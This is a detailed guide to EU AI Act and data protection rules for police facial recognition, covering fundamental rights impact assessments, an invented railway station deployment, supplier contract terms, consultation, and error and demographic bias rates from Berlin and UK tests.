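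The police must also be looking for specific people, though they need not always know their names. If they learn that a terrorist group plans an attack at a certain time and place, they may compare passers-by with images of the group's members without knowing which members will carry it out.

Police may use live identification for a purpose the AI Act permits, such as finding a kidnapped child, only if their member state has a law that allows this use. A member state may permit fewer purposes than the Act does, or none.

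The police must then complete a FRIA and register the system in an EU database, in a section closed to the public. Each use also needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The authorisation must limit the period, area and people concerned to what is strictly necessary. Under the Commission's guidelines, the area should not normally be an entire city.

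Both the FRIA and the authorisation thus require an assessment of necessity and proportionality. The European Commission expects the police to assess the system in the abstract before they first put it into service, and to set out the circumstances of each operation in the request for authorisation. A force that searches for a missing child and later for a murder suspect could rely on the same FRIA, if it covers both purposes, but would need two authorisations.

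In an urgent case, police may start live identification without authorisation if they request authorisation within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. They may also register the system late. In the Commission's example of a live shooter, registering within 24 hours might be reasonable. Article 5 has no similar exception for the FRIA, so a force that might need live identification in an emergency has to complete the assessment beforehand.

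An operation must meet these conditions even if it is called a trial. The EU's Digital Omnibus widened the scope for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions, but the Article 5 prohibitions still apply to such tests.

### Searches of recorded footage

The same equipment can often be used for both live and retrospective searches, so the distinction depends on timing. According to the European Commission, a search stops being live at the latest once the person has probably moved on from where the camera filmed them. Screening visitors with software as they enter a concert is live use, while a police search of the recording afterwards to identify an attacker is retrospective. An officer who secretly photographs someone in the street and immediately searches a database may come under the live rules.

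Article 26(10) of the AI Act prohibits the police from making untargeted retrospective searches without any link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of an offence or a specific missing person. They need authorisation for a retrospective search for a particular suspect or convicted person in an investigation, but they may request it up to 48 hours later without showing urgency.

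An exception covers the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If a shop camera records a robbery and police compare the robber's face with their database to find a name, that search would appear to fit the exception. If they then search a week of railway station footage for the man they have named, they are looking for a known suspect and need authorisation.

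| | Live use (Article 5) | Retrospective use (Article 26(10)) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Forbidden, with listed exceptions | Allowed as a high-risk use, with safeguards |
| Offences | For suspects, only serious offences listed in Annex II | Any offence, but each use must be strictly necessary to investigate a specific one |
| National law under the AI Act | Must expressly permit the use | No special law needed, though the Law Enforcement Directive still demands a legal basis |
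| Authorisation | Before each use, or a request within 24 hours if urgent | Before the search or a request within 48 hours, except for initial identification |
| FRIA | A condition of authorisation | Required by Article 27 |
| Decisions about people | No adverse legal decision based solely on a match | The same |
| Start date | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

Police must keep records of both live identification and retrospective searches. They must notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each live use. They must document each retrospective use in the police file and report to the same authorities every year. Member states may adopt stricter rules for either type of use.

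### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's Digital Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. For systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The postponement covers both Article 26(10) and Article 27.

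If a provider places a system on the market, or a deployer puts it into service, before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only if someone significantly changes its design on or after that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A police force that buys search software in early 2027 and leaves its design unchanged might not have to carry out an Article 27 assessment until 2030. A private retailer's system has no equivalent deadline.

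The AI Act's timetable does not affect data protection law or FRA's advice. Both DPIA duties have applied since 2018, so a controller that starts using face recognition today cannot wait until 2027 to assess it.

### Whether the assessment under Article 5 is already due

Under Article 5, police can be authorised to use live identification only if they have completed a FRIA "as provided for in Article 27". Article 5 has applied since February 2025, but Article 27 will not apply until December 2027. Police who want to use live identification before then need to know whether they can do so without a FRIA.

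The European Commission addressed this gap in its guidelines, writing that deployers of real-time systems should follow the FRIA requirements of Article 27 between the start of the prohibitions and the start of the high-risk duties. The guidelines give the end of that period as 2 August 2026, the date planned at the time. The Omnibus has since extended the period, but the Commission's reasoning concerns the gap itself and doesn't depend on when it ends.

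The Omnibus added new prohibitions to Article 5 but did not change the paragraph that requires a FRIA for live use. It gives older systems extra time, but expressly "without prejudice" to Article 5, so a police force cannot rely on the 2030 deadline to avoid that assessment.

A police force could still argue that a reference to an article that does not yet apply creates no present duty, and that live use for now needs only a permitted purpose, a national law, registration and authorisation. The Commission's use of "should" in this passage gives the argument some support. So does the status of the guidelines, which are non-binding according to *Prohibited practices*, a web page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

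The argument is weak because a law can use another article to describe what an assessment must contain without making that article apply in full. The police would also have to explain why the legislator allowed exceptions to the ban from 2025 but left one of the main safeguards on those exceptions without effect for nearly three years. Elsewhere in the same guidelines, the Commission states that the police "must have conducted" a FRIA before deployment.

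The better reading is therefore that the law already requires a FRIA for live police use, though only the Court of Justice can settle this authoritatively. Until it does, a force that starts without a FRIA risks operating unlawfully. Preparing one early has little downside, since the force would need it anyway if it started using the system after December 2027. It is less certain whether the police already have to notify the results under Article 27, so they should ask the market surveillance authority.

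### Italy's new rules

These dates affect a decision in Italy. On 24 June 2026, the government sent parliament a draft decree on police use of AI. The Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) presents it as a measure to adapt Italian law to the AI Act. The draft covered both live identification and retrospective face recognition at places and events with public security needs.

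*Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (Magenta, 2026) reported on 31 July that the EU had objected to the draft, warning Italy that using AI to monitor citizens would breach the AI Act. The cabinet approved the decree with changes on 4 August. The main changes concerned the collection of biometric data in public places, according to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026). Il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reported that the new safeguards included checks by both a prosecutor and a judge, a ban on permanent biometric archives and the deletion of images after seven days.

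The final text is Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026. It appeared in the official gazette on 15 September and took effect on 30 September, according to *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), an article in NT+ Diritto, the legal news service of the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Police may now identify people in real time in the cases the decree lists, with authorisation from the judicial authorities. The decree also bans biometric databases built through mass, untargeted collection of information from the web.

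Italian police have had a legal basis for live facial recognition since 30 September, but the decree that permits it is not evidence that any camera is scanning faces. The trade press nevertheless described this as the start of live operations. *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) referred to a "deployment" on 1 October, the day after the rules took effect. An assessor should not cite Italy as evidence of how live use works in practice.

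The decree satisfies only one of the conditions in Article 5. Before an Italian force first uses live identification, it must also complete a FRIA, register the system, obtain authorisation and carry out the DPIA that data protection law requires. If the Commission's reading is right, the force cannot put off the FRIA until Article 27 takes effect in December 2027.

*Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a paper submitted for a parliamentary hearing on the draft in July, devoted a section to fundamental rights and data protection assessments. Its first section concerned retrospective recognition of people who enter places or events with public security needs. Such use needs careful checking once Article 26(10) applies. Police could search footage of a football crowd for someone who threw a flare, but a routine search of everyone who attended,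 with no link to an offence or a genuine threat of one, would be untargeted.

### Four cases

The table applies the questions to four common uses. In these examples, the boarding gate only compares each passenger's face with their own passport, and the supermarket acts on its own initiative.

| Use | DPIA | Position under the AI Act | FRIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police live camera in a shopping street | Yes, under the Law Enforcement Directive | Forbidden unless the police meet every condition in Article 5, and high-risk if they do | Yes, before first use. On the better reading, already due |
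| Police search of recorded footage | Yes, under the Law Enforcement Directive | High-risk, with the extra rules in Article 26(10) | Yes, from 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2030 for older systems without significant design changes |
| Airport boarding gate | Yes if high risk is likely, under the GDPR. A busy airport should expect to need one | Normally neither forbidden nor high-risk | No |
| Supermarket watchlist | Yes, under the GDPR | High-risk, but outside the ban on live police use | No, because the supermarket is not a public body and does not provide public services |

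Small changes can alter these answers. If the police start searching recorded footage while the crowd is still in the square, they may need to meet the conditions for live use. If the airport links its gates to a police watchlist, the gates no longer only verify passengers, and the police become responsible for a separate law enforcement use.

The AI Act does not require the supermarket to carry out a FRIA, but its watchlist may still be unlawful. The GDPR bans processing special category data unless an exception applies, and the supermarket may not qualify for one. Its DPIA must also consider risks to people's rights and freedoms, including the risk that staff wrongly accuse a customer of theft.

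## Planning the assessment and describing the deployment

The law determines whether an organisation must carry out an assessment, but it leaves much of the method open. Article 27 of the AI Act lists what a FRIA must contain: how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, whom this is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It doesn't specify who should be on the team, whom they should consult or in what order they should work. Assessors can fill these gaps with methods that human rights organisations first developed for companies.

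### The usual sequence of steps

The UN *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the starting point for most of these methods. They are not a treaty and impose no legal duties of their own. Under them, companies should carry out "human rights due diligence", which means assessing their effects on human rights, acting on the findings, tracking whether the action works and communicating the results. The assessment has to cover risks to people as well as to the company, so it includes the harm to a customer whom guards wrongly detain because of a camera system, even if the customer never sues.

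The Guiding Principles don't insist on a human rights impact assessment by that name. The Danish Institute for Human Rights, Denmark's national human rights institution, developed one as a practical way to follow them. Götzmann, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Human Rights Impact Assessment Guidance and Toolbox*, divide the work into five phases:

1. **Plan and scope.** Decide what the assessment covers, who will carry it out and whose rights are at stake.
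2. **Gather information.** Collect documents, visit the site and interview people, so that there is a record of conditions before the project starts.
3. **Analyse effects.** Work out which rights the project affects and how badly.
4. **Reduce harm.** Choose safeguards and give named people responsibility for them.
5. **Report and monitor.** Publish the findings and check later whether the safeguards work.

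Consultation runs through all five phases, and the phases overlap. During an interview in the second phase, the team may learn of a group it overlooked in the first and then have to change the scope.

The institute designed the toolbox for large business projects such as mines and factories, so a police force needs to adapt it. Company assessments have mostly taken place after the activity began, whereas the AI Act requires a FRIA before first use. Assessors can also visit the people who live near a mine, but the people passing a street camera change from minute to minute.

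In December 2025 the institute and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation, published a version for the AI Act. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025) is mainly for public authorities. It also has five phases. ECNL's online course, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, summarises them as planning and scoping; assessing and mitigating impacts; deciding on deployment and reporting publicly; monitoring and review; and consultation throughout.

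The main change is that the decision whether to deploy now has its own phase. Under the older sequence, a team could move from listing harms to listing safeguards without asking whether the project should go ahead. The number of phases varies between methods, and *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an advice note for EU-funded researchers, uses only two. The number matters less than whether the team can still recommend against deployment at the end of the assessment.

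None of these methods is binding, but the AI Act provides for an official questionnaire. The European AI Office was drafting it with FRA's help when FRA published *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Deployers will still need to gather the information before they can fill in the questionnaire.

### Starting before procurement

The AI Act doesn't require deployers to start the assessment before procurement, but the United Nations recommends starting as early as possible because the way an organisation structures its contracts can already increase or reduce human rights risks. A police force that has agreed to pay for five years of software will also find it hard to accept a recommendation not to use it.

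The force can scope the assessment before it invites bids, use the results to write the technical specification, and finish the analysis after testing the chosen system. It should make the final decision only after that test.

An assessment takes longer than many project plans allow. The Danish Institute carried out eleven with the food company Nestlé between 2010 and 2015, and Götzmann and colleagues report that they typically took six to seven months. Planning took two to three months, and gathering information took about six weeks, including 70 to 80 interviews during the country visit. Drafting took another four to five weeks, and the local subsidiary then took about a month to decide who would carry out each recommendation. Assessing one station should require less travel than assessing a multinational's supply chain, but a force that appoints its assessors in July and wants live cameras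 in September has probably left no time to change the plan.

Before the main work begins, the organisation should write terms of reference, a short document that states the purpose, method, timetable, resources and expected reports. Götzmann and colleagues suggest scoping first, then writing the terms for the remaining phases, because scoping shows how much work there is. They also want the terms to include a plan for carrying out the recommendations, so that the report leads to action.

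### Who should be on the team

A team made up only of police officers and software engineers is likely to miss some of the rights at stake. In FRA's 2025 interviews, respondents in law enforcement disagreed about whether a fundamental rights assessment was necessary, and none mentioned the presumption of innocence or the right to a defence. The sample was small, but a wrong match can directly affect both rights.

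ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, wants assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from someone who has it. For face recognition, the team also needs an officer who knows how stops work in practice, someone who can test the software, the data protection officer, and a buyer who can turn the findings into contract terms. At least one member should know the neighbourhood and its languages.

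The team's independence is harder to arrange. Götzmann and colleagues argue that assessors should be independent of the organisation they assess, because people may not trust findings produced by its own staff. But the AI Act makes the deployer responsible for the assessment and lets it do the work itself. An internal team also has the advantage of seeing operational plans that the police would not show to outsiders.

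A force can combine the two by having an outside group help supervise an internal team. When the mining company Goldcorp commissioned an assessment of its Marlin mine in Guatemala in 2008, a steering committee with members from Guatemalan civil society, a shareholder group and the company chose the assessors and set the scope. A police force might invite a defence lawyer, an equality body and a local association to a similar committee, and allow them to publish any disagreement with the final report.

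The team needs a senior sponsor. In ECNL's course, Ioana Tuta of the Danish Institute advises checking whether a senior leader is accountable for the assessment and whether the team has a mandate to advise against deployment. If the police chief has already announced the launch date, the team probably lacks that mandate in practice.

### An invented example: cameras at a railway station

In this invented example, a police force in an EU member state plans to use live face recognition at a railway station that 100,000 people cross each day. Its watchlist contains 450 suspects and 50 missing people. The force wants to run the system for twelve weeks and hasn't yet chosen a supplier. National law permits live identification of both groups, but a court must authorise each operation.

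Eight cameras would cover the four entrances from the first train to the last, so the system would scan everyone who uses the station. For simplicity, the example counts each person once a day. A real description should state whether its figures refer to people or to passages, because a commuter who leaves in the morning and returns in the evening passes the cameras twice.

Demonstrations often begin in the square outside the station's main entrance, and a night shelter for homeless people stands next to the station. Neither appears in the force's first draft, which describes the site only as a "transport hub". The assessment team learns of both by visiting on a Saturday and again late in the evening.

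### What the description must settle

An assessor can judge the effects of a deployment only if its description is specific. The table compares the force's first draft with a version the team could assess.

| Item | First draft | Revised description |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Improve security at the station" | Find suspects in serious offences listed in Annex II of the AI Act, and find missing people |
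| Legal basis | General police powers | The national law that permits live identification, and a court authorisation for each operation |
| Sites and hours | "Station area" | Eight cameras at four entrances, from first to last train for twelve weeks. None may film the square |
| Watchlist | "Wanted persons" | 450 suspects and 50 missing people. A named senior officer approves each entry, reviews the list weekly and removes people within 24 hours once the reason for including them ends |
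| Image sources | "Available images" | Custody photographs of suspects, and photographs of missing people from their families. Each image carries a date and a source |
| Retention | "As long as necessary" | The system deletes the templates of people who don't match at once. Records of alerts stay in a restricted file for three months |
| After an alert | "Officers respond" | One officer compares the images before another approaches the person. Officers record the outcome of every alert |
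| Links to other databases | Not mentioned | No automatic imports from the national wanted list, and no exports to other surveillance systems |

Article 27 covers much of this in general terms, but not how someone is removed from a watchlist or where the images come from. A careful assessor includes these points anyway. Data protection law also has rules on keeping data accurate and deleting it.

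The purpose in the first draft would fail a legal check because Article 5 does not permit live face recognition for general security. The revised purpose is permissible in principle, but the court would still have to approve the search for the particular people on the list.

The watchlist deserves particular attention. In 2019 FRA found no laws or other guidance on who would be included in potential watchlists, and *Policing FRT*, by INCLO, an international network of civil liberties organisations, describes the criteria as usually unknown or entirely opaque. The rules for removing people matter as much as the rules for adding them. If prosecutors drop a case and nobody updates the list, officers may later stop an innocent person even though the software has matched the face correctly.

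A short retention period can work against the person concerned. Deleting all alerts after a day would protect privacy, but a traveller who complained about a wrongful stop two weeks later would find the evidence gone. The revised plan therefore treats passers-by who trigger no alert differently from people whom officers may have stopped. The force would have to justify the three-month period, and it might need to keep an individual record longer while a complaint is open.

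The instructions for officers should cover each category on the list separately. A suspect may face arrest, but an instruction to "detain and identify" would be wrong for a missing adult, even if the match were correct. That person may have left home to escape violence and have every right not to return, so officers should check that the person is safe and ask what they may tell the family.

Connections to other systems can change a deployment without anyone deciding to change it. If the watchlist automatically copied the national wanted list, it could grow from 500 people to 5,000 overnight. If each alert also triggered a search of number-plate cameras, a scan at one entrance could become a record of someone's journey across the city. INCLO recommends considering such connections and the system's whole lifetime, including how the police eventually destroy the templates. The force should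 treat any new connection as a reason to reopen the assessment.

### What to demand from the supplier

The force needs information from the supplier to complete its description. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 13 will require providers to give deployers information about accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. Until then, the force depends largely on the information it can obtain through the contract.

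The force can demand most of this information as a condition of bidding. The bid should name the algorithm, its version and its developer, because the seller may have licensed the software from another firm. It should include full test reports, with the kinds of images and the thresholds used, and say where the developer got its training images. The force should also ask how the software performs on people like those who use the station. INCLO criticises police forces that fail to ask robust questions about how their technology performs on the people they use it against.

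A promise of "high accuracy" in a contract is almost useless because nobody can tell when the supplier has broken it. A useful clause specifies the measure, the test conditions and the consequence of failure. One company that uses AI in recruitment told FRA that ten different measures of bias could lead to ten different conclusions, so the parties should choose the measure before they see the results. The contract also has to secure access to the data needed to calculate error rates.

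For the station, the force could include these terms:

- **Testing.** An independent tester chosen by the force measures errors at the station with volunteers, at the threshold the force intends to use. The final payment depends on the result.
- **Updates.** The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any change to the algorithm and installs it only after the force has agreed and repeated the relevant tests.
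- **Passengers' images.** The supplier may not use them to train or improve its products, and the system logs every occasion on which its engineers connect remotely.
- **Disclosure.** The force may give technical information to courts, regulators and its assessors, and may publish error rates. The contract lists the few details that stay confidential.
- **Withdrawal.** The force may suspend or end the contract without penalty if the assessment advises against deployment or a court refuses authorisation.
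- **Subcontractors.** The same terms bind any firm whose software or services the supplier uses.

These terms are examples of good practice, and no law prescribes them in this form. They fit the United Nations principles, under which states keep their human rights obligations when they privatise services and should make their expectations clear in service contracts. If the supplier handles personal data for the force, data protection law requires further terms.

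A small police force can gain bargaining power with a large supplier that may otherwise refuse to negotiate by buying jointly with other forces or by making the terms part of the tender, so that every bidder has to accept them. If no supplier will allow an independent test, the force should question whether it can responsibly use any of the products on offer.

### Consulting the people affected

The AI Act encourages deployers to consult affected people when they prepare a FRIA (Recital 96) but doesn't require it. The United Nations principles call for "meaningful consultation" with potentially affected groups, in a way that takes account of language and other barriers. Consultation can also give the police information they lack. For example, a shelter worker could tell the team that many residents enter the station at night to keep warm, so they would pass the cameras far more often than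 a commuter does.

At the station, the team should speak to passengers, railway staff, the shelter, groups that organise demonstrations, and communities that police already stop frequently. It should also speak to disability organisations because, as INCLO notes, a former UN special rapporteur documented bias in some face recognition algorithms against people with conditions such as Down syndrome or a cleft lip.

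The team will need different methods to consult different groups. A survey at the ticket barriers would reach commuters, but someone who fears the police is more likely to talk to a trusted organisation. The team should explain the plan in plain language, including what happens after an alert. It should avoid asking only whether people support catching dangerous criminals, because nearly everyone does and their answers would give little information about their views on the cameras.

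Telling suspects that they are on the watchlist could allow them to escape, so the team may be unable to consult them directly. In such cases, the United Nations suggests consulting credible independent experts, including human rights defenders and others from civil society. For the station, these might be defence lawyers, organisations that support former prisoners, and people whom police have wrongly stopped. They can comment on the criteria for the watchlist and the rules for removal without seeing any names. For the missing people, the team could ask charities that work with runaways and victims of domestic violence.

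Outside experts can't check whether a particular person belongs on the list. The force could ask an independent lawyer with security clearance to examine a sample of entries, but this would be oversight and wouldn't replace consultation.

People on the list may also have a right to be told later that they were on it. FRA cites a 2016 judgment of the Court of Justice, *Tele2 Sverige*, under which authorities must notify those affected as soon as doing so can no longer jeopardise the investigation. The case concerned access to telephone and internet records, and FRA applies its reasoning to watchlists. The force should therefore decide from the start who will review whether each person can be notified, and when. Otherwise a person could spend twelve weeks on the list without triggering an alert and never have the chance to challenge their inclusion.

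Consultation is weak when it can't change anything. ECNL lists token input with no influence among the signs of a poor assessment, along with relying on the supplier's assurances and failing to consider alternatives. Suppose the force signs its contract in March, holds one evening meeting with local shopkeepers in April, and reports that it "engaged with stakeholders". It has consulted people who may benefit from the cameras, after making the main decision, and left out the people most likely to be harmed by them.

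A better report lists the main concerns, what the force changed in response and why it rejected the rest. If the shelter asks the force to keep its nearest entrance free of cameras, the force might agree, or it might explain that suspects could then use that entrance to avoid the system, and the shelter could challenge either answer.

The team should also check who has not taken part while there is still time to include them. Götzmann and colleagues report that the assessors at the Marlin mine noticed some groups were underrepresented and spent eight more days interviewing them. At the station, if a month of interviews included no homeless people, the team would have reason to go back to the shelter. Strong support among everyone else would not make up for the gap, because a majority of passengers can't consent for the people officers are most likely to stop.

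## Measuring errors and who bears them

Suppose a supplier promises the police at the invented station that its software makes the right decision 99% of the time. If ten of the 100,000 people who cross the station in a day are on the watchlist, a system that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate but would find none of the ten. The police need to know how many people the system would wrongly flag, how many it would miss, and how often an alert would be correct.

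### The formulas

- **False positive identification rate** = false alerts ÷ people who pass the camera and are not on the watchlist
- **Miss rate** = people on the watchlist who pass the camera without an alert ÷ all people on the watchlist who pass the camera
- **Share of alerts that are correct** = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)

The denominators are easy to confuse. FRA defines the miss rate correctly in its 2019 paper, but later describes the same rate as a share "among all negative" when it reports a German test.

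To turn the rates into numbers of people, let *N* be the number of people who pass in a day, *W* the number of them who are on the watchlist, *f* the false positive identification rate and *m* the miss rate. Then:

- false alerts = *f* × (*N* − *W*)
- true alerts = (1 − *m*) × *W*

*W* counts only the people on the watchlist who pass through the station. The list contains 500 people, but on many days perhaps none of them takes a train there. A supplier can measure *f* and *m* in a test, but it cannot know *W*, so it cannot promise that a given share of alerts will be correct.

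### The Berlin station test

From August 2017 to July 2018, the German federal police tested three face recognition systems at Berlin's Südkreuz station. About 300 volunteers supplied their photographs for a test watchlist and carried transponders. The transponders recorded when each volunteer passed, so the police could count misses as well as false alerts.

FRA reports that when the three systems were combined so that an alert from any one was enough, the miss rate was 8.8% and the false positive identification rate was 0.34%. When all three had to agree, the miss rate rose to 31.9% and the false positive identification rate fell to 0.00018%. The table applies these rates to 100,000 passers-by.

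| | Any one system | All three agree |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts a day | 340 | 0.2 |
| True alerts if 10 passers-by are on the watchlist | 9 | 7 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 2.6% | 97% |
| True alerts if only 1 is on the watchlist | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 0.3% | 79% |

In the first column, 0.0034 × 99,990 gives 340 false alerts and 0.912 × 10 gives 9.1 true ones. The ten is an assumption, since nobody knows how many wanted people pass through a station. If the true figure is one, the number of false alerts hardly changes, because almost everyone who passes is still not on the list. Over a 20-hour day, 340 false alerts would mean about one every three and a half minutes.

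The stricter setting looks far better, but its false positive rate is based on very little data. The German government's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018), an answer to questions from members of parliament, reports that the systems checked about 2.01 million people in the second half of the test. If the police calculated the rate of 0.00018% from that total, it corresponds to only about four false matches, and a few more or fewer would have changed the rate considerably.

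The reference photographs also made the task easier in the second half of the test, which produced the rates above, because they came from the station's own surveillance cameras. The government did not think this affected the test, since other stations have similar cameras. The first half used high-quality portraits. According to the police report, as quoted by the members of parliament, the police missed 23.3% of the volunteers and wrongly flagged 0.67% of other people in that half when an alert from any one system counted. At those rates, 100,000 passers-by would produce 670 false alerts and about 8 true ones. A force that takes its reference images from custody records and families, as at the invented station, should expect results closer to those of the first half.

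An alert need not lead to a stop. The German federal government expected officers to recognise false matches by comparing the two images, but the test did not examine whether they could. An assessor should therefore count false alerts and wrongful stops separately.

Newer systems can produce far fewer false alerts than Berlin's looser setting. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts (99.5%) from the London Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were correct, and the false positive rate was 0.0003%.

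A deployment can have a low false positive rate and still find no one. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that police on London's railways scanned more than 500,000 faces and had one false match, but made no arrests directly from face recognition. Neither British result includes a miss rate. As FRA points out, nobody knows whom a system has missed in real use, so only a test with volunteers can measure that rate.

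### Threshold and watchlist size

Two photographs of the same person can receive a low similarity score because of poor light, a turned head or the years between them, while photographs of two people who look alike can receive a high one. Because the scores for same-person and different-person pairs overlap, a higher threshold removes some true matches along with the false ones. Requiring three systems to agree has a similar effect, because a face must pass three tests instead of one.

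The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows the trade-off for a current live system. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, ran the software on video of 401 volunteers who had walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff in 2022. The watchlist contained about 180,000 images, far more than police normally use.

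| Threshold | Miss rate | False positive rate, 180,000 images | Expected false positive rate, 1,800 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6.2% | 1.20% | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 8.3% | 0.52% | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 10.7% | 0.17% | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 13.3% | 0.05% | Less than 1 in 100,000 |
| 63 | 16.9% | No false alerts | Less than 1 in 100,000 |

These numbers apply only to this product. A threshold of 55 in one supplier's software has no fixed equivalent in another's.

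The last column depends on the length of the watchlist, because every face on it is another chance for a false match. If each comparison produces a false match with probability *p*, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match against *n* faces is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *n* × *p* when the result is small. A list one hundredth as long therefore produces about one hundredth of the false alerts, while the miss rate stays roughly the same.

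A supplier's false positive rate means little without the watchlist size. If the force bought this software, set the threshold at 55 and gave each of the 500 people on its list one image, it could expect about one false alert every two days, or some 40 over the twelve weeks. If an automatic link to the national wanted list increased the list to 5,000 people, it could expect about five a day.

### From the laboratory to the street

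Many of the best published scores come from good photographs. FRA cites tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that found an error rate below 0.2% in searches of 12 million people. For its 2019 study of demographic differences, NIST used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from government databases, but none from video surveillance.

Street cameras capture faces in uncontrolled conditions. An earlier German field test, described in EUCPN's *Biometric face recognition as a police search tool*, found that lighting and quick movements considerably influenced the results. In the National Physical Laboratory's live test, the share of volunteers recognised at threshold 55 ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. This range was slightly wider than the one between demographic groups. Some of the variation may be due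 to the mix of volunteers, which differed from day to day.

Even this test was easier than many real deployments. All the filming days were bright and sunny, and the organisers asked volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. The reference photographs were from the same day as the video, whereas a custody photograph may be several years old. A police force that uses face recognition in winter, with older pictures and commuters reading messages, should expect to miss more people.

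Poor images are also a problem in retrospective searches. In November 2026, inspectors found that some users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting.

Assessors should also check how the supplier reports its miss rate. Testers often state it at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%. At the station, that setting would wrongly flag 1,000 people a day, so the force would need a stricter threshold, which would raise the miss rate.

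### Differences between groups

FRA recommends testing accuracy for different population groups, because an overall rate can mislead. The recommendation is not binding, and the legal duty to keep personal data accurate sets no maximum error rate and does not specify which groups to test. Whether a measured difference amounts to unlawful discrimination is a separate legal question.

The largest tests are American. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), the researchers knew people's race in the police photographs but only their country of birth in the other collections, so they compared people born in 24 countries in seven regions with relatively little long-distance immigration. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, reports that false match rates for people from East Africa were up to 100 times the baseline in one-to-one comparisons.

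The identity verification company Verihubs quotes an example from a further NIST report, published in 2022. At a threshold that produced one false match in 25,000 comparisons for Polish men aged 35 to 50, the rate for Nigerian women aged 65 and over was about one in 35, or roughly 700 times as high. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* has a newer table of differences by age, sex and race, last updated in March 2025, but it covers one-to-one comparison, so it is more useful for judging a passport gate than a street camera.

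The Security Industry Association objects that such ratios sound worse than they are, because nearly all the false match rates outside Somalia were below 1%. That may be reassuring for one-to-one verification, but at an error rate of 1% per comparison, searching a list of 500 people would almost certainly produce a false match. Identification systems need much stricter thresholds, so the one-to-one results cannot simply be applied to them, either as reassurance or as criticism.

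The industry makes a stronger point in the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, which reports that NIST found "undetectable" differences in false positives in the identification algorithms of six suppliers. Large gaps are therefore not inevitable, and a buyer can reasonably ask for software without them. But this result applies to the versions that NIST tested and to photographs from official databases.

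British police had been using software with large gaps. On 4 December 2025 the UK Home Office published results for Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, which its *Summary* (2025) identifies as the algorithm for searching the Police National Database. The full report, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), used photographs of the same 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody images, divided almost equally between women and men from Asian, Black and White groups.

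The testers ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of them. That result doesn't measure errors for people who are not in the database, because without a threshold every search for them returns wrong candidates. The testers ran another 3,914 searches to measure these errors. At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned at least one false match in 2.7% of them.

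Within that average, the rate was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women. It was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%). The table shows these results beside those of the 2026 live test. All the results come from watchlists or databases of about 180,000 images.

| Group | Retrospective: false positives at 0.8 | Retrospective: misses at 0.9 | Live: false positives at 50 | Live: misses at 55 |
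|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 3.1% | 0% | 10.8% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 1.0% | 0.44% | 7.6% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 9.9% | 2.67% | 12.2% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 17.0% | 0.59% | 5.7% |
| White women | 0.1% | 7.9% | 0% | 11.2% |
| White men | 0% | 9.5% | 0% | 13.5% |

Changing the threshold can shift the burden of errors from one group to another. At a threshold of 0.9, the retrospective software made no false matches, but it missed more Black men than people in any other group. An assessor who looks at only one kind of error, or only one threshold, may not notice which group bears the other errors.

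False matches also affect different people in the two uses. A live camera can wrongly flag a passer-by, whom officers may then stop. A retrospective search can wrongly identify someone in the database, who may have been nowhere near the crime.

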